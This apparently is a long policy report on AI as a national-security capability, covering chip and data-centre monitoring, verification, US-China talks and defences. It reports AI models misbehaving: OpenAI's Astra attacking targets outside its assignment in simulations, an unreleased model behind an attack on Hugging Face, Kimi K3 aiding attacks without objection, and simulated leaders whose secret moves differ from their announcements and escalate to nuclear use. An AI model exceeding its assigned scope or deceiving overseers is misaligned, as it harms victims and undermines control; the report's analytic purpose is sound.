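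Making bold proposals easier to discuss is a weaker benefit, since it helps bad ideas as much as good ones. The choice of works also favours Hatz's conclusion. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so a work whose only conclusion was that nuclear history offers no guidance would probably not be among the 43. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but it cannot establish whether the analogy leads them to better policies.

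Hatz is more sceptical about copying institutions. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are common, but most of the studies she reviews also stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Even the popular comparison between chips and uranium has limits, because chips are not radioactive and nobody can recall a model's weights after their release. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He thinks governments could reduce verification to a problem they have handled before if they focused on hardware and developed the methods in advance. He also expected them to accept less intrusion than they did for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a low priority. The incidents of 2026 have probably raised that priority, though not yet enough for rivals to admit each other's inspectors.

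### Which tools carry over

Declarations, random checks and inspectors stationed at a few important sites carry over best to AI, provided the agreement concerns hardware. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) could stay at certain facilities around the clock and examine every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. An inspector at a data centre's gate could count arriving chips in much the same way, but could not stop anyone from sending a model out over the network.

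Governments can borrow several features of the chemical weapons ban. It defines weapons by their purpose, legally requires companies to report, and combines prohibition with protection against attack. Governments can also adopt cyber planners' assumption that secrets leak and defences become outdated. Counting AI systems like missiles would mislead them, because a model can run in thousands of copies one day and a handful the next. Deterrence applies to AI only where a government controls the attack and the victim can identify that government, so it does little to prevent accidents.

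### AI as a change in the other three classes

For much military planning, AI is better treated as something that alters nuclear, chemical and cyber capabilities than as a fourth capability alongside them. A nuclear planner needs to know whether AI makes submarines easier to find or false warnings more likely. A chemical weapons planner needs to know whether AI could enable more people to make the weapons. A cyber planner needs to know how quickly attackers using AI can find new flaws. Specialists in each field already know what the older capability can do, so they can judge how AI changes it.

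Allison and Herzog apply this approach to the spread of nuclear weapons. They subtract the world's ability to detect a secret programme, *D*, from a country's ability to hide one, *P*. They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so detection leads by 30. They expect AI and other commercial technology to raise *P* steadily until progress levels off, while governments improve *D* in jumps, usually after a crisis.

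If *P* doubled every two years at first and *D* stayed the same, hiding would overtake detection after about 2.6 years. A crisis that raised *D* to 70 would delay this by only about a year. The starting values are illustrative, and Allison and Herzog do not offer the model as a forecast. The model also combines very different kinds of help into one number. Advice on designing a bomb does not provide the material for it, so AI would matter more if it helped a country build enrichment plants small enough to hide. Satellite analysts can also use AI to look for such plants.

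A separate category for AI still makes sense for two subjects. One is the supply of chips, data centres and skilled people that every use of AI depends on, which planners can compare between countries much as they compare steel or oil. The other is loss of control over AI, which fits none of the older categories. Someone also has to follow frontier models, because a new one could slightly improve nuclear, chemical and cyber capabilities at once, and each group of specialists might consider the change in its own field too small to report.

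## What can be monitored of a rival's AI

The American intelligence agencies published no figure for China's AI capacity in their 2026 threat assessment, but private researchers have published several, based on trade data, satellite photographs, company papers and tests of models that anyone can download. These figures are fairly good for chips, buildings and the abilities of published models, but poor for what a rival's armed forces do with any of these, which is what a defence planner most wants to know.

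### Chip production and smuggling

Chips give the earliest warning, because a developer needs them before it can train a large model. Analysts estimate how many a country makes from company accounts, purchases of manufacturing equipment and the supply of parts. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 America's Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these ratios mean Huawei produces about half a per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. For 2028, Nvidia's projected advantage is 11 times in memory and 9 times in computing per gigabyte, which would put Huawei at about one per cent.

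If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would have 11 times as much memory and could produce about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia. An analyst who missed the smuggling would underestimate Huawei's output by a factor of 11, though Nvidia would still be far ahead. Nobody publishes figures for smuggled goods, and court cases reveal only the smugglers who were caught, often long afterwards. Analysts can also find evidence by taking chips apart. In 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights opened a Huawei AI chip and found a part made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

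Records of legal sales can also mislead. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Cipher Brief reported that no chips had arrived, because Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese ones. Counting licensed chips as delivered could greatly overstate China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. Even delivered chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows about three months between sale and use.

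Chip counts also overstate what Chinese developers can do with the chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. But a government can pool its chips, so China does not need to match Nvidia's total output to train one very capable model for its armed forces.

### Construction, power and cooling

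Big data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers usually get a rough location from news reports and company statements, then search satellite pictures for a large building with rows of cooling units and backup generators and an electrical substation beside it. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In the United States, analysts can also read local permits, which often list the generators.

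Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site in Inner Mongolia where workers started clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, so anyone watching had 20 months' notice. The researchers could tell it was running because satellite images showed coloured smears on its cooling fans. Many satellites photograph each colour a moment apart, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour. In March 2026, vapour was rising from the first building's cooling towers but not from those of another building, which still had a crane over it. The researchers did not count the other building as running until May.

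Analysts express a site's computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its speed. By August, three buildings at Horinger were running, with enough electrical capacity for 170 megawatts of computing equipment and a speed of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI updated that estimate in November, when the newest picture behind it was 11 weeks old. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the institute cut the figure from 89,000 that day after revising the number of chips. A planner who had treated the older figure as a measurement would have wrongly concluded that the site's computing had declined.

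Satellite photographs can show when a company has overstated its computing capacity. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his company's data centre in Tennessee, had reached one gigawatt, but satellite pictures showed cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists' study found similar mismatches between company announcements and visible construction. It is harder to prove from photographs that a site does not exist. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent, and sites below 100 MW are easy to miss. A government that wanted to hide its computing could spread it over several such sites, or put it in an old factory beside a river and use the water for cooling.

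Analysts can estimate a data centre's power use from its cooling equipment. They multiply the number of cooling units by the capacity of each one and subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. A Google data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, 5.5 metres across, which implies about 210 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the site gives almost the same figure. The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and got 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. It now expects an estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. It also uses thermal images taken by drones at some sites, but a foreign analyst could not easily get such images of a site in Inner Mongolia.

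### What a 946-megawatt site could compute in 90 days

An analyst can use a data center's power capacity to estimate how large a model its owner could train there. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946 MW, second to a site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 is American, so an analyst in Beijing would make this estimate for it, and an analyst in Washington would do the same for a Chinese site.

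1. **Chips.** An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, and its share of the server and network about as much again. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 946 MW is enough for some 680,000 chips.
2. **Peak speed.** Epoch AI gives the H100 a top speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the format it thinks most frontier training runs use. Together the chips could perform 1.35 × 10²¹ operations a second.
3. **Utilisation.** Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, it reported reaching about 40 per cent of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which the H100 handles half as fast. That is about 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak.
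4. **Time.** Ninety days are 7.8 million seconds.

The product is about 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations, or 210 times the European threshold for systemic risk.

Figures from the Chinese company DeepSeek imply a similar rate of utilisation. It reported training its V3 model, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in 2.66 million chip-hours, largely with 8-bit numbers. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so the chips ran at about 17 per cent of their peak speed.

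The count of 680,000 chips is too low for the real Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million H100-equivalents. Its chips are newer than the H100 and do more work per watt. Huawei's chips do less work per watt, so a site with Colossus 2's power and Horinger's efficiency would have only about 450,000 H100-equivalents.

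| What changes | New value | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 680,000 chips, 20 per cent utilisation, whole site on one training run | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Power, by a factor of 1.4 | 676 MW or 1,324 MW | 1.5 × 10²⁷ or 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Type of chip | 450,000 or 1.16 million equivalents | 1.4 × 10²⁷ or 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation | 17 or 40 per cent | 1.8 × 10²⁷ or 4.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Share of the site on one training run | Half | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
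| Everything, downwards | All the low values | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Everything, upwards | All the high values | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |

The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest. Even the lowest is 42 times the European threshold, so the owner of such a site can clearly train a very large model. But the range is too wide to show which of two close rivals is ahead. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a 24-fold increase takes 32 months, whereas most estimates of China's lag are well under a year.

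Rates for converting electrical power into computing capacity also go out of date. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, but the record for computing has grown faster, so computing per watt at the largest sites has been doubling about every two years. An analyst who still assumed 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2028 would badly underestimate a new site's computing capacity.

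### Purpose, methods and military use

The calculation gives an upper limit on what the owner can do at a site, but does not show what the owner does there. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models for customers, and has no present plans to train models there. Training and running models look much the same from orbit, and the company could switch some of the chips to training without altering the building. Training makes thousands of chips work in step, which can cause swings in power demand that a grid operator would notice, but a foreign analyst seldom has the grid operator's data.

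A photograph also doesn't show whether a developer has found a more efficient way to train its models. Military use may be even harder to see, because a finished model that takes up one terabyte can run on one or two servers, which a headquarters could keep in a basement.

Some of the missing information appears in print. The figures DeepSeek published with its V3 model revealed both its methods and its efficiency. Other papers appear a year after the work or never. Analysts can sometimes learn from the absence of publications. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. The same inference is much weaker for AI, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. In 2023 OpenAI published almost nothing about how it had trained GPT-4, while selling the model to the public.

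Job advertisements can point to a project before it has any results. If a submarine design institute began recruiting people to train large models, a naval analyst would want to know why. Analysts can collect advertisements and professional profiles automatically within days. But employers copy old advertisements, leave posts unfilled and use fashionable words to attract applicants, so a rise in advertisements that mention AI is weak evidence of a new programme.

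Procurement records come closest to showing military use because they list what an army asked for, but analysis of them can lag. The CSET study of Chinese requests for bids, published in 2026, covered requests from 2023 and 2024. Civilian records can provide more recent information. In September 2026, a local government in Inner Mongolia announced a completion filing for another building at Horinger, and Epoch AI used it to predict that the building would be running by late December.

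### Tests of released models

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so foreign laboratories can run and test them soon after release. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared them with closed American models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service.

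One test had 70 short hacking tasks, and the models got five attempts at each. The tasks ranged in difficulty from the level of a data analyst with no security training to that of a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute estimates from these results that the gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

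That range understates DeepSeek's lag on long tasks. In the simulated attack, its model did worse than an American model that was seven months older and not among the best even then, so the lag is more than seven months. The institute treats this test as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and they lack the active defenders an attacker would meet in a well-protected network. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the Chinese models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns against applying the result to anything but cyber tasks.

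A gap in months can also hide a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched February's American models on the short tasks. In April, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already brought some of the largest advances in hacking the institute has ever measured. The four-month figure measures only how long ago American models were at GLM's level, so it does not show how long Chinese developers will need to reach the level of Mythos.

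DeepSeek has the advantage on price. A run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the American models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's for the price of one with the American models. The extra attempts would help if the attacks failed through bad luck, but not if the model lacked a necessary skill.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called CAISSI, also tests Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American one on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. In 2026 it joined the British institute to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measured how far a model got towards a working attack. The Decoder reports that Kimi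 K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that it helped with attacks without objecting. One possible explanation for the margin is distillation, training a model on a stronger one's answers, which may teach routine work better than the hardest steps.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using data collected by others on general abilities. These figures describe the gap between the United States and China only if China's best models are the ones it publishes.

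### Models that nobody outside has tested

Developers use and test models internally before release, and they never release some of them. An unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders would have underestimated what the company had in July 2026. If American developers hold a model for *a* months before release and Chinese developers hold theirs for *b* months, the true gap between them is the published gap plus *a* minus *b*. With a published gap of five months, the true gap is seven months if *a* is three and *b* is one, but zero if *a* is one and *b* is six.

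The public record doesn't give precise values for *a* or *b*. Large Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have legal obligations to the state, which could let the armed forces use a model before customers do. American companies may also give their own government early access.

An analyst could look for indirect signs of a secret model. A site might run at full power for months without releasing a new product, well-known researchers might stop appearing at conferences, or hackers might do things that no published model can help with. Each sign has an innocent explanation, such as a failed training run or a better-paid job. Spies and intercepted messages might show whether such a model exists, but a government with such evidence would keep it secret.

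### What verification would add

Analysts can use satellites and tests without the rival's permission. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a party is keeping an agreement, and most of it requires the rival's cooperation. With that cooperation, inspectors could learn things that analysts now have to guess, such as the type of chip, which alone changed the estimate above by a factor of 2.6.

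| Method | What it could establish | How mature it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | Makers already number their chips, but no international registry exists | Smuggled chips, and chips made in secret |
| Inspection of data centres | Number and type of chips, and whether declared use fits capacity | Long practice at nuclear and chemical sites, none known under an AI agreement | Undeclared sites, and owners' secrets |
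| On-chip location reports | Roughly where a chip is | Working software exists, but its use is optional | No information about what the chip is doing |
| On-chip records of work | Whether the chips did the training the owner declared | Research | Nobody has tried it against a state determined to cheat |
| Study of a model's inner workings | What a model has learned to do | Early research | Experts do not agree on how to read the results |

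Inspectors could check a registry of chips by sampling only a few hundred. If one per cent of the registered chips had disappeared, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the registry held a hundred thousand chips or ten million. This check would not detect chips that the owner had never registered.

The United States could collect some of this information without China's consent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a rule requiring companies to identify their customers, because otherwise it cannot know how China uses its computing power. The article also expresses hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate of China's total, which suggests that specialists who follow the subject do not know whether one exists.

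A server at a known place can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may have been busy. Nvidia developed optional software of this kind in 2025. The political obstacle is probably bigger than the technical one. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that July to explain alleged hidden controls in chips it sold to China, and a chip that reports to an American server would confirm their suspicions.

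Checking what chips did is much harder. In one approach, the chips regularly store a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. Inspectors later pick a short stretch, rerun it with the declared data and compare fingerprints. For the training run worked out above, repeating even a thousandth of the work would take 1,000 H100s about two months, so inspectors would have to choose very short stretches or own a sizeable data centre. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors would have to accept small mismatches between fingerprints, which a cheat might exploit.

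None of this would reveal a model's purpose. Inspectors would need to infer its intentions and skills from its weights, and Fujimoto and Benz judge that current methods for doing so cannot produce evidence that all experts would accept.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments took nearly three years to agree to talk, and they have not agreed to any such checks. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea of an emergency channel to a 2023 meeting near San Francisco. When delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and raised export controls instead. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally sees American proposals for limits "as being a trap". A chip registry would meet the same objection,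 since Washington could use it to enforce its export controls. Alarm over Mythos revived the idea of an emergency channel in the spring of 2026.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the technology "SI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither announcement provides for inspections, exchanges of data on chips or access to models.

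It is also unclear what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into a website in either country could count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, which the United States has not yet decided to do. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

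The channel is limited as a source of intelligence because the sender chooses what to report. A warning about an escaped model could reveal a model that the rival did not know existed. A government would have the most reason to stay silent about its most advanced system.

Later meetings have added promises but few details. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could help each side understand how the other measures danger, even if neither shares its results. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions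 and not to let AI act on its own in "major military actions". The Chinese news agency's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. Either version of the promise would be very hard to verify, because no sensor could detect from outside whether an officer had considered a computer's recommendation or merely approved it.

The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of the guardrails or of when anyone would negotiate them. The timing was awkward because, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Washington had tightened its chip controls only days before the summit and China had threatened countermeasures.

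Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time is right for AI arms control and recommend confidence-building measures, which aim at openness rather than limits. One such measure would have each government declare its largest data centres and announce very large training runs in advance, as nuclear powers do for some missile tests. The other side could compare the list with its own satellite photographs and, if they showed fans turning at a large unlisted site, ask about it through the new channel.

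## Which defences are needed

Monitoring will miss some of what a rival has, and it gives no warning of an accident at a friendly company. A government therefore also needs defences that work when it does not know who or what will attack. These defences must protect its computer networks, its control over nuclear weapons, its population against chemical and biological attack, the AI models, and the images and data that analysts and commanders rely on.

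### Computer networks

In 2024 the best AI models could barely manage beginners' hacking tasks. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded in two of ten attempts. It failed to complete a simulation of an industrial control system, as had every other model tested on it by then.

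With a two-in-ten chance of success per attempt, an attacker who can try ten times has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if nobody notices the failures. AISI also found that models got further through the network when it let them use more computing, so an attacker could improve those odds by paying for more.

However, the test favours the attacker because, as AISI points out, its simulated networks contain no defensive software and models are not penalised for setting off alerts. If defenders had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, they would notice about 80 per cent of attacks before the last step. Unreliable alarms can therefore be valuable, provided that somebody is watching them and can cut off the intruder.

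Tests on real products give more cause for concern. The security company Irregular gave models goals to achieve against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy tasks rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and on medium tasks from 15 to 30 per cent.

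On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to restrict its product. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities.

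Such restrictions give defenders time. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including water, health and communications providers, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). That time ends when someone releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. Open models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, but may need longer to match Mythos.

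The time helps defenders more if they repair their systems quickly. An organisation that fixes half its remaining flaws every month has 6 per cent of them left after four months. A water company that needs a year to fix half, because it can seldom switch off its pumps, still has 79 per cent. Publishing a repair can make the water company less safe until it installs the repair, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw, and a model helps them do this faster.

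President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 to speed up the repair of software flaws. He told the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators would find and confirm flaws, decide which to repair first and coordinate the release of patches. He also told agencies to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities more access to security tools, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, was preparing a compulsory directive on AI-enabled threats, but its directives can bind only civilian federal agencies.

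The main thing the United States lacks is a way to get repairs into privately owned equipment on time. Finding more flaws would do little for a utility with one overworked technician. The British government has begun to try frontier models in its own cyber defence, but its *When AI leaves the lab* warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to this work. A more useful measure would be the number of days between a model finding a flaw and the owner fixing it.

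Restricting access also doesn't stop an agent that attacks without instructions. In simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29 per cent of runs, up from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI (2026) describes these as supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it already trusts. Alarms and tested backups also help against these attacks, because they work whether the intruder is a person or an AI.

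### Nuclear command and control

Every nuclear power that has taken a public position on AI says that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put this into American law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill forbids using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The text her office published (2026) also lists nuclear command, control and communications among "high-consequence" uses of AI.

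Other rules for military AI in the committee's bill would also help. Operators would have to be able to intervene in a system or shut it down, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in a central repository, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). But the office that would test whether systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds, according to Liang.

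The ban may not become law. The House passed its own, less detailed bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. By mid-November the full Senate had not taken up the committee's version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and negotiators were working on a compromise. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that the talks were in their final stage in early December. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire.

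Even as law, the ban would cover only the last step. Like the statement by Xi and Biden, it would leave out the software used to detect an attack. Better warning software would not remove the danger of a launch on a false alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 99 per cent of its alarms will be false, and officers will be right to doubt them. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in a thousand a day. Leaders would then be inclined to believe an alarm, but about one in eleven would still be false.

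Officers therefore most need an independent check when time is short, so they should have at least two sources of warning that do not share sensors, software or training data. They should also see the original readings as well as the computer's conclusion. Nuclear forces need to be able to survive an attack, so that a president can wait before responding. In the United States, the Pentagon and the command that operates the nuclear forces are responsible for these arrangements. The US government has published no rule on how far AI may go in interpreting warnings, apart from the broad promise it made with Britain and France in 2022.

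### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Some of the evidence about how AI might advise leaders comes from a simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then secretly chose one of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Its choice could differ from its announcement. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

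In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for targets on or near the battlefield. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. No model chose any of the eight concessions of various sizes available to it, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

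The models also behaved differently when a game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, it would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of losing all four open-ended games. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

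Several other features of the design probably made the games more violent than a real crisis would be. Some instructions told a model that it was the aggressor and that its opportunity might not come again. Each game had a winner, which gave the models a reason to take risks that a real leader might refuse. A rule meant to represent accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, but never a milder one. This rule caused two of the three all-out wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. No people played the same game, so the study cannot show whether officers would have been more restrained under those rules. Newer models have since replaced all three models in the study, and may act differently.

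Payne's study is good evidence that a model can seem cautious in one exercise and aggressive in another. It is weak evidence about how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war, and Payne does not suggest that anybody wants language models to make nuclear decisions. A staff that tested its planning software only in exercises without deadlines could wrongly conclude that it is safe. The staff should run the same crisis with and without a deadline, change nothing else, and compare the software's advice with that of experienced officers. The test would also show whether the software ever recommends a concession, which matters because a program that never mentions one narrows a president's choices even if it makes no decisions.

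### Chemical and biological attack

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second completed the main series, but the difference was not statistically significant.

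The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than it appears, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. With about 76 people in each group, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI had more than tripled the success rate. The group with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though those differences could be due to chance.

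Developers have since given higher risk ratings. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The trial tested beginners with older models, so its results are compatible with this judgement. Someone who already has a laboratory and trained staff may gain more from good advice than a novice who lacks basic laboratory skills. But Anthropic's judgement does not come from a comparable trial, and no published trial of novices in a laboratory has used models from 2026. Repeating the 2025 trial with a current model and more participants would be the best way to narrow the disagreement. There is even less public evidence on chemical weapons.

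Early detection helps against any infectious disease. If infections double every five days, a health service that notices an outbreak 15 days sooner faces an eighth as many cases. Testing waste water and arriving travellers can give this early warning even when doctors do not yet know what to look for. Such testing does not help against a chemical attack, which harms people within minutes or hours. For that, cities need detectors and rescue crews with protective suits and antidotes.

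Stockpiles are most useful if they hold supplies that work against many agents, such as good masks, which protect against almost any agent inhaled as fine particles, whereas a vaccine protects against only one disease. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the American national stockpile held about 12 million ready-to-use N95 masks, while officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion in a severe year. The health department runs that stockpile, not the Pentagon, so military planners can leave it out of the defence budget without having to justify the decision.

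Companies that make DNA to order can also control who gets dangerous genetic material by checking orders and customers. Government rules in the United States have been weak. A 2024 framework applied only to buyers with federal research money, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise it. A buyer turned away by one company can go to another with weaker checks, so screening needs to cover the whole market, including foreign suppliers. Researchers led by Microsoft showed in 2025 that screening software missed some AI-designed proteins. An update caught most of them, which suggests that companies will have to keep updating the software.

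Developers of specialised biological models can leave dangerous data out of training. AISI found in October 2026 that this works well for protein models whose weights anyone can download, while preserving their legitimate uses. But the protection may not survive further training, so leaving out data is a way to delay misuse. Control over physical materials still helps after the knowledge has spread.

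### AI models and data centres

A rival can steal the weights of another country's AI model, copy what the model does or sabotage the project. Each threat calls for a different defence, and some of these defences interfere with each other.

Insiders are an obvious route for theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files to a personal account, mostly about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The secrets described in the case did not include model weights, but an employee with access to weights could try the same method.

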